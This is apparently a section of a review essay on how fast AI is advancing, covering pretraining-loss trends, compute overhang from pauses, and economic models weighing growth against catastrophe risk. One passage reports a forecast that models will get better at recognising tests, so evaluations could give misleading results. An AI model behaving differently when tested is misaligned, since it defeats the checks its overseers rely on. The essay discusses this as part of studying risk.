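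A third measure, pretraining loss, shows the sharpest change. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example of showing a model "I really like" and looking up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average over many such predictions:

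Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.69 to about 50 percent.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on code that the company had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

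The bend is sharp partly because the earlier line is so flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on. In 2024 OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could have hidden some earlier progress, but that change came too early to explain the fall in loss that began in 2026.

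Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), compares loss with the company's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
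| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The broader indexes also show no break in 2026 matching the one in OpenAI's loss. A METR research note of 5 December 2026 suggests that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss doesn't measure. The sevenfold figure therefore describes one ingredient of progress at one company, not a sevenfold speedup in AI as a whole.

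### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

If AI is causing the acceleration, the pace may keep rising as AI improves, but if the cause is a new training method, it may settle at a higher level.

The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but outsiders can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), METR found that progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, and guessed that AI was the main cause. Because the company's training compute was not growing any faster than before, Davidson takes the speed-up as evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute. The finding is still consistent with a more moderate view, that compute caps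 the speed-up at several times today's pace.

The forum writer nostalgebraist proposes a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI could do little research. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company got a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic's later speedup doesn't show that AI was speeding up its own development.

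Anthropic's internal figures show that AI does much of the work, but they are a poor measure of how much research has sped up. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had quadrupled their output, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

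Choosing what to try next is harder to automate. Favaro and Clark describe a test on 129 moments when Anthropic's researchers had gone down an unproductive path. Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step than the human in 64 percent of them, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the human's choice was already strong, models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

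Work that AI can't speed up will limit the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Anthropic's engineers already produce code faster than people can review it. Favaro and Clark expect similar bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Even with more intelligence, people can't learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades, or hold an election before the constitution allows. Favaro and Clark conclude that these bottlenecks will set the pace of change most people feel, even if AI research runs as fast as the available computers permit. That is plausible, and the public may therefore get little warning from daily life of how fast laboratories are moving.

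### How a pause could end in a jump

The overhang argument says that slowing down now may cause a more dangerous acceleration later. It goes as follows:

1. AI progress depends on the supply of chips and on methods for using them well.
2. Suppose developers stop training more capable models while factories keep making chips.
3. Capabilities stay level, but the amount of compute available for the next model keeps growing.
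4. When the pause ends, a developer can use all of that compute at once.
5. The next model is therefore much more capable than the last one anybody tested.

Researchers combine chips and methods into a measure called effective compute. If a developer triples its chips and better methods let each chip do the work of four, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens every year. Without a pause, effective compute grows by about 23 percent a month. After a one-year ban on training, the first new model could use twelve times as much effective compute as the last one.

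That model would be no more capable than the one developers could have built by the same date without a pause. The pause would delay the intermediate models, then replace twelve small steps with one large one. It would lower the average pace but increase the step size, so whether it made people safer would depend on what developers did with the year and how they restarted. Regulators could avoid the jump by limiting developers to 23 percent a month when they resume, but only if every developer complied.

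The 2023 case for short timelines and a slow, continuous takeoff, which reconstructs OpenAI's strategy, relies on this argument and some other premises. There was little unused compute in 2023, and there might be more later, perhaps after a breakthrough in chips or a surge in investment. Coordination was easier because only a few laboratories led the field, and they needed data centres too large to hide. Those laboratories were all Western and openly acknowledged the risks, whereas the developers that replaced them might be less careful. Time would also be more useful during a takeoff than before it, because researchers could study powerful systems directly and governments tend to act once they can see a danger.

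The argument depends heavily on the last premise. One reader guessed that a six-month pause might shorten the later takeoff period by about three months. If that is right, pausing is a bad trade only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a stock of unused compute within a few months. gw's working hypothesis is therefore that the 2026 fall in loss came from the release of an overhang, even though nobody had ordered a pause. One reason for the gap, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, is that training models to reason for a time brought similar gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. If gw is right, racing ahead doesn't reliably use up an overhang, because companies neglect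 one ingredient while another is cheaper to improve. It is somewhat reassuring that the broader capability indexes did not jump when the loss fell.

The evidence on coordination and leadership is mixed. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss data to support joint limits, as supporters of the 2023 case would have hoped. But more efficient methods have helped developers with less compute, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, so an agreement among Western laboratories now covers less of the field, and a large data centre is a less reliable sign of who is building powerful AI.

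### What each kind of pause leaves behind

Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan says public estimates have usually been too high.

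This means that what a pause stores up depends on what it stops. The table uses the same invented growth rates as before, threefold a year for chips and fourfold a year for methods.

| What stops for a year | Growth in effective compute used | Stored for the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of new chips | Fourfold | Little, apart from money and idle factories |
| Research on methods | Threefold | Little |
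| Training of more capable models | None | Twelvefold: chips and methods |
| Training and research | None | Threefold: chips |
| All three | None | Little |

Suppose methods matter more, so that chips only double each year while methods improve sixfold. A pause on both training and research then stores a twofold gain instead of a threefold one, so the classic overhang shrinks. A pause on training alone still stores a twelvefold gain, but most of it consists of ideas, which companies can copy in an afternoon and spies can steal. Chips are easier to control because they are expensive and inspectors can count them.

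A limit on pretraining loss would pause one kind of AI progress while others could continue. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays Anthropic's concern that laboratories under such a limit could spend the time finding better training methods, or rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Replying to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman objects that algorithmic progress would keep accumulating, and that its theft by China would probably end the slowdown suddenly. Stein-Perlman would rather restrict AI research itself.

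Restrictions on research also create overhangs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute to improve capabilities, and estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The remaining chips could serve customers or run safety experiments, but a company could switch them back to capabilities research. If companies must instead wait before using a new model to improve its successors, finished models accumulate during the wait. Larsen, Lifland and Westover discuss both problems in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and that a restriction may not cause a jump at all if it is lifted gradually or never lifted.

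Chips and methods are also harder to separate than the table suggests, because some methods help much more at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It made training about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small experiments, and 28 times as efficient in experiments a hundred times larger. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives an estimate of 91 times.

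A freeze on chips might therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and a stockpile of chips might make existing methods more valuable when a pause ended. This makes Kaplan's claim weaker evidence that the hardware overhang would be small. Kaplan also thinks compute may be the most important resource for AI research, so extra chips would speed up the search for new methods after a restart. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect of scale to be small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, but wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

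### Smooth curves and sudden dangers

A smooth measure of progress can hide a jump in what a system can do. Suppose a cyberattack takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability r, independently of the others, the attack succeeds with probability r¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
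| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

Measured reliability would rise by less than five percentage points, while the attack went from almost certain to fail to almost certain to succeed. Real attackers can recover from some mistakes, so the change may be less abrupt. But the example shows why a limit on loss, or on any average score, doesn't guarantee that danger will rise in small steps.

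Nobody yet knows how to predict particular abilities from loss. Yudkowsky remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Pachocki also expects models to become better at recognising tests, so a developer could run the right test and still get a misleading result.

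The result also depends on how much compute the tester uses. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving when they get far more compute for a task than they used on any task in training. A laboratory might give such a model a day to break into a protected network, see it fail, and approve its release. A customer who let it run for a month could then discover that it can break in, even though no one had trained a new model.

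## Economic models of growth and catastrophe

Even if a slowdown doesn't lead to a sudden jump later, it keeps people exposed for longer to dangers that already exist. Each extra decade with nuclear weapons, for example, is another decade in which somebody may use them. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, make the most general version of this argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They examine how fast technology should grow if the only goal is to avoid human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, and conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

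### Less time at each dangerous level

In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin with pure state risk, so the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Write A for the level of technology and h(A) for the hazard per year at that level. The cumulative hazard is the sum over time:

H = ∫ h(A) dt

If technology grows at a constant rate g, it rises by dA = gA dt in a short time dt, so dt = dA/(gA). Substituting this into the sum gives

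H = (1/g) × ∫ h(A)/A dA = S/g

The constant S is the sum of the danger at every level that technology passes through, and it doesn't depend on speed. Doubling g therefore halves H. Raising technology by 1 percent takes about six months at 2 percent growth and three months at 4 percent, so a society growing at 4 percent spends half as long at each level. If S is 0.01, the probability of catastrophe is about 39 percent at 2 percent growth and 22 percent at 4 percent.

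This holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than today's. Faster growth brings the danger sooner, which may raise the hazard for people now alive, but society would have had to pass through those levels anyway. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down. Someone who cares only about the next twenty years might want to delay a dangerous period, while someone who cares about the next million years would want to get through it quickly.

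Faster growth can reduce total risk only if it lasts. A boom followed by a slump that returns technology to its old path leaves society no further ahead, and it can raise total risk if the boom temporarily takes society to a more dangerous level of technology.

S also has to be finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough as technology advances. Otherwise catastrophe is certain in the long run at any constant growth rate, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner infer that growing faster can't make it more likely. But growing faster can make it happen sooner, and they acknowledge that a society with a small constant hazard might otherwise expect to last for a very long time.

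Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, unless the present level is perfectly safe. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a society has a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. Going back to an earlier level doesn't help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would then live through the nuclear standoffs again.

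### Why risk might rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard would eventually fall because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Economists have proposed a similar pattern for pollution, called a Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air. *Securing posterity*, an early popular version of the argument published in Works in Progress, concludes that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety.

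In the 2024 model, a planner decides what share x of potential consumption people get to enjoy. The planner gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning dangerous products or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard is

h = c × A^α × x^β

Here c is a constant, α sets how quickly technology raises the hazard, and β sets how strongly sacrificing consumption reduces it. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner sacrifices none of it and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich, extra consumption adds little, while the future they could lose has become more valuable. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard falls.

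How far the hazard falls depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In the model, a society has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that catastrophe is certain eventually.

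Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with γ = 1.5, technology growth of 2 percent a year and a present hazard of about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. They then suppose that technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead. This removes the next ten years of hazard:

Reduction in H = 0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ exp(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

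The leap raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Expecting faster growth can also help before anyone is richer, because a more valuable future gives the planner a reason to protect it now.

After the peak, the hazard declines very slowly. With the simulation's values, it eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, which means it takes about 170 years to halve. Roughly nine-tenths of the remaining cumulative hazard comes after the peak, so a society could follow the model's recommended policy fully, see the danger start to fall, and still have most of the risk ahead of it.

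### When hurrying adds danger of its own

Step risk works differently. In a 2016 model by the economist Charles Jones, developing a new technology is like a round of Russian roulette. The total danger depends on how many technologies society develops, regardless of the time between them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard proportional to the pace of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If the pace doubles, the hazard per year is 2^ζ times as high, but society spends half as long on each stretch of progress. If safety policy doesn't change, doubling the pace therefore multiplies the cumulative step risk by 2^(ζ−1). That risk stays the same if ζ is 1, as in Russian roulette, and doubles if ζ is 2. A value above 1 makes sense if hurried developers skip checks, or if several new technologies interact in ways that nobody has time to study. In the earlier example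 of an agent that changes itself, small steps were likewise safer only if risk grew faster than step size.

The following example uses invented numbers. It combines the state risk from before with a step risk for which ζ is 2:

H(g) = 0.01/g + 25g

| Growth rate | State risk | Step risk | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0 | 0.125 | 2.125 | 88% |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 71% |
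| 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 4% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 71% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 93% |

The safest rate is the one at which a small increase in speed adds as much step risk as it removes state risk:

0.01/g² = 25, so g = √(0.01/25) = 0.02

Growth of 1 percent and growth of 4 percent are equally dangerous, because a society growing at 1 percent spends too long exposed to existing dangers, while one growing at 4 percent creates too many new ones by hurrying. If existing dangers were only a quarter as large, the safest growth rate would fall to 1 percent. If ζ were 1 instead of 2, the step risk would be the same at every speed, so faster growth would always be safer.

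The 2025 version of the paper reaches the same general result. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, the safest growth rate may be finite if step risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but it stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. This doesn't show that today's rate is too low, because a positive rate could be half a percent or 10 percent. In the example, a society growing at 4 percent would become safer by slowing to 2 percent. 2PM therefore goes too far when it tells executives that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Trammell and Aschenbrenner say only that below the safest rate, faster growth involves no trade-off between consumption and safety.

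Slowing down also differs from stopping, because a society that slows down still takes every step eventually. If all the danger came from taking steps, stopping would be safest, since society would never take the later ones.

A good safety policy can make speed less dangerous. In the 2024 model, once the planner has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's β of 2 and γ of 1.5, this limit is 5 instead of 1. The limit is higher because one safety measure can cover several developments at once. For example, testing wastewater for new diseases protects against leaks from every laboratory in the area, however many experiments are under way. But each laboratory also needs its own protective equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overstates how much protection developments can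 share.

### Nobody sets safety policy for the whole world

The planner in these models weighs consumption against safety on behalf of everyone. In the discussion under Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 post about the first version of the research, two readers endorsed Carl Shulman's criticism that this assumption leaves out nearly all of the problem. He argued that a world that made decisions as the planner does would have no nuclear weapons and would have prepared for COVID-19 after SARS. Real governments bear only part of the harm they risk causing, and politicians care about their own terms in office. Fear of conquest can also lead a country to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich it is.

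One reply was that the neglect of future generations matters more than the division of the world into countries. The United States might pay perhaps ten times as much to reduce the risk of extinction if it valued foreigners as much as Americans, and thousands of times as much if it gave future people full weight. Shulman answered that concern for the distant future can also make conflict worse. While the United States was the only nuclear power, some scientists argued for a preventive war because they feared totalitarian rule might last forever.

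Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster growth. They argue that a slowdown would make people safer only if the policy failure were severe and lasted a long time. There is good reason to think the failure is severe. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if they count only the interests of people now alive. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent only about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates what society gives up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters.

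The growth argument can hold even when policy is imperfect, if richer societies spend at least somewhat more on safety and the spending works. Trammell and Aschenbrenner emphasise that the argument doesn't support deregulation. In their model, growth makes people safer partly because it leads society to adopt strict regulation of dangerous technology sooner.

Another dispute is whether extra wealth would reduce the most worrying dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's high risk is temporary, according to a *Summary* of the paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's 2020 model comes from consumption, while the most worrying real dangers probably come from new technology. A society could consume less without becoming any safer from an engineered virus. The later model partly answers this objection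 because its hazard rises directly with technology.

However, the later model also assumes that β is larger than α, so a society can always reduce the hazard by keeping its consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. Nobody has measured either number for AI, and both could change. Safety measures might be weak now and become powerful once people have reliable AI to help them. They might also stop working when AI systems become too capable for people to supervise, in which case more spending would buy little safety.

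### Speeding up AI alone

This argument may be wrong about AI even if it is right about growth in general. The derivation of H = S/g assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together, including safety research and the institutions that use it. *AI acceleration*, an essay about the 2024 paper in the newsletter Faster, please!, applies the result to AI alone. It argues that if safe AI takes ten steps to develop, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces exposure, and that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all".

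Suppose instead that a safeguard will take twenty years to build however fast AI advances, and that dangerous AI will arrive in fifteen years at the present pace. People will then live with dangerous AI and no safeguard for five years. If the hazard during that time is 2 percent a year, H is 0.10. If developers speed up AI so that it becomes dangerous after ten years, the safeguard will still take twenty, so the unprotected period will last ten years and H will double to 0.20.

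In a more extreme example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the hazard equal to the level of technology multiplied by a protection factor that falls on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time, H, is 2, and the society has about a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls so slowly that H is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

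They therefore agree that promoting some technologies and discouraging others may be better than speeding up or slowing down everything. Their example is supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes diseases easier to engineer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if transformative AI could arrive soon, a few years in which protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones might be very valuable.

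How much risk a delay adds depends on the hazard at the level of development where society pauses. One reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 post cited Ord's estimate that human-made dangers have about a 19 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If growth stopped immediately, the reader thought, the risk might fall to between 0.3 and 4 percent, since most of the danger comes from technologies that don't exist yet. Another participant replied that Ord's figure covers the whole century and that the present hazard is much lower. If the present hazard were 1 percent per century, stopping growth might reduce it only to 0.8 percent, because most of it comes from existing dangers such as nuclear stockpiles.

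That reply defends growth, but its numbers also imply that a delay would add little risk. At 1 percent per century, ten more years at today's level of technology add only 0.001 to H. At the simulation's 0.1 percent a year, they add about 0.01. If the delay reduced the risk from AI from 10 percent to 8 percent, that reduction would outweigh the added exposure at either rate. Waiting after dangerous AI exists could add much more risk. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, ten months add 0.1 to H. The exposure argument is therefore a stronger objection to a long stay at a dangerous level than to a delay before society reaches it.

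The length of the Kuznets curve also matters. The reader who cited Ord's estimate noted that the model's graphs cover hundreds of years, while people who worry about AI usually think in decades. If AI arrives before society is rich enough to spend heavily on safety, the extra wealth comes too late. A reply pointed out that AI might speed up growth and compress the curve into a few decades. That would help only if governments turned the new wealth into working safeguards just as quickly.

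### How much danger faster growth is worth

A society might knowingly accept some extra risk in return for a better life. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI development and when they should stop. The goal is total well-being, so the best choice is not necessarily the safest.

In the 2023 working paper, Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each and value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times their consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

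(value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption) × hazard < growth rate

The left side is now 6 × 1 percent = 6 percent, which is less than 10 percent, so society should use AI. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption, and they should stop using AI when that ratio, now 6, reaches 10.

The stopping point depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the probability of extinction along the way is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one in three. If γ is 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57 percent richer and have faced a 4 percent risk. If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the left side is already 12 percent and they should never start.

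Speed itself hardly matters in this calculation. If AI raised consumption by 5 percent a year with a hazard of 0.5 percent, people would stop at the same level of wealth after facing the same total risk. Jones's model is about how much progress to pursue, and he assumes that moving faster doesn't make a given amount of progress more dangerous.

Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI, where all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. The table shows the highest probability of extinction worth accepting when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2 percent a year.

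| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. Longer lives can justify a much larger risk, because people can weigh years of life gained directly against years lost to extinction. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Bostrom's argument that people now alive might accept a high risk also depends on longer lives.

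Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for the Kuznets curve requires γ to be above 1, and a high γ also makes the society in Jones's model cautious about AI. With their value of 1.5, Jones's formula gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 10 percent for AI that speeds up growth but doesn't lengthen lives. Someone who expects rich societies to spend on safety should therefore be fairly reluctant to risk developing AI for wealth alone.

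Giving the future more weight lowers the limits on acceptable extinction risk when there are no medical gains, because extinction destroys more that people value, but with medical gains it can raise them above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, no discounting and no extra growth, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. These calculations treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, which would lower the limits.

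The model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Jones suggests that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer reduce the risk, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. With γ = 2 and no medical gains, a society facing a 10 percent risk should refuse AI today, but should accept it if safety research brought the risk below 4.9 percent.

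## Models of when to advance and when to pause

Jones's calculation leaves out the harm that can occur while waiting for AI to become safer. People keep dying of other causes, and existing AI systems may do damage. In several models from 2026 that include these harms, a pause is worthwhile only if it produces safety knowledge fast enough to make up for them.

### How long existing people should wait

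Bostrom's comparison between humanity and a heart patient leads to a simple calculation. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching it today, with probability x that it kills everyone at once, lengthens the average life if

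(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 0.97

By this measure even a 96 percent risk of extinction would be worth taking. But the calculation compares launching today only with never launching. In Bostrom's next model, people can also wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, and the best waiting time is

T = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction from launching today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, launching today is best.

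Take a risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent of its value each year, so that r = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.0513. With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400,

T = (1/0.0513) × ln[0.5 × (0.025 + 0.0513)/(0.025 − 0.0007)] ≈ 8.8 years

By then the risk has fallen to 32 percent, and the average person can expect 774 more years of life, counted from today. The same formula gives these results for other rates of progress:

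| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when progress happens at an intermediate speed. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

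The best wait also depends on how people value the distant future. If they discount future years at 3 percent a year, the centuries after a launch count for less, and the best wait in the 5 percent case rises to about 15 years. If they also expect life after a launch to be twice as good, the best wait drops to just under six years.

### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and fully deploying it. In the first phase, researchers have to practise on weaker systems and guess what the final one will look like. Once it exists, they can test it, modify it and use it as a research assistant. He expects safety research to then advance very rapidly for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, at roughly its earlier rate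 for several years, and very slowly after that.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of research before AGI removes 10 percent of the risk and the first year of research afterwards removes 60 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, delaying AGI by a year lowers it to 45 percent, while pausing for a year after AGI lowers it to 20 percent. Either delay leads to about the same number of deaths.

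Many of Bostrom's settings therefore favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AGI would normally arrive in five years, but the best plan is to hurry and launch it after 1.3 years.

Tests can help people decide when to end the pause. In another version of the model, nobody knows the system's initial risk, which could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Just before the first test, the estimated risk, averaged over the possible values, is 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing, instead of setting a launch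 date in advance. This assumes that the people in charge follow the results and that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

The burst of progress after AGI is also an assumption. Anthropic's experiments with automated safety researchers make it plausible for faults that already have good tests, but they offer less support for faults that nobody knows how to measure.

The harm from a pause also depends on conditions during it. Nearly finished AGI might increase that harm by helping people make bioweapons or raising the risk of war. Better medicine would reduce it. Bostrom calculates that if deaths from ageing were going to fall by 90 percent within five years, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than in ten years at today's death rates.

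### What the calculation leaves out

The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that these models include only people now alive, when he and many others care about future generations. He also thinks the models leave out what people actually want. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be offered a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for accepting some risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030.

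Häggström also finds it shocking that the paper never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as dying patients who would accept the risk. But failing to rescue someone differs from exposing them to a new danger, and the models treat the two alike.

Bostrom says the paper supports no particular policy. In reply to similar criticism online, he said concern for existing people could be part of a more plausible moral view, so it is worth working out what that concern implies. Häggström worries that policymakers will act on the conclusions anyway, while Bostrom can say he never recommended them.

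The best plan depends heavily on whom the model counts, and even modest concern for the future can make it more cautious. One reader changed the model so that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. In the 5 percent case above, this would lengthen the best wait from 8.8 to about 22 years and halve the risk at launch, from 32 to 16 percent.

Existing people also have conflicting interests. An 80-year-old may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the optimal wait.

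### How a pause can go wrong

A good pause in a model may be a bad one in practice. Apart from overhang and the risk of handing the lead to less careful developers, Bostrom lists several ways this could happen:

- A pause comes too early and seems pointless, so people refuse to pause later when it would help.
- Regulators add paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer.
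- An exemption for national security moves the work into secret military projects.
- A temporary pause becomes permanent, perhaps because whoever is in charge always prefers to wait a little longer.
- Enforcing a pause requires a system of control that governments later abuse.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for these, so we can't conclude from the list that pausing does more harm than good. The list does suggest that the design of a pause matters as much as its length. He is most favourable to a pause in which a leading developer uses up part of its own lead, because this needs no new bureaucracy and ends when a competitor catches up.

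### A hazard equation that includes safety knowledge

In Bostrom's models, AI poses a single risk at launch. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models danger that builds up throughout a takeoff. A laboratory divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The hazard per month is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × exp(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and F′ is its pace, the capability gained per month. The first term, h(F), is state risk, the monthly danger of having a model that capable in the world. The second term is step risk, where k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard.

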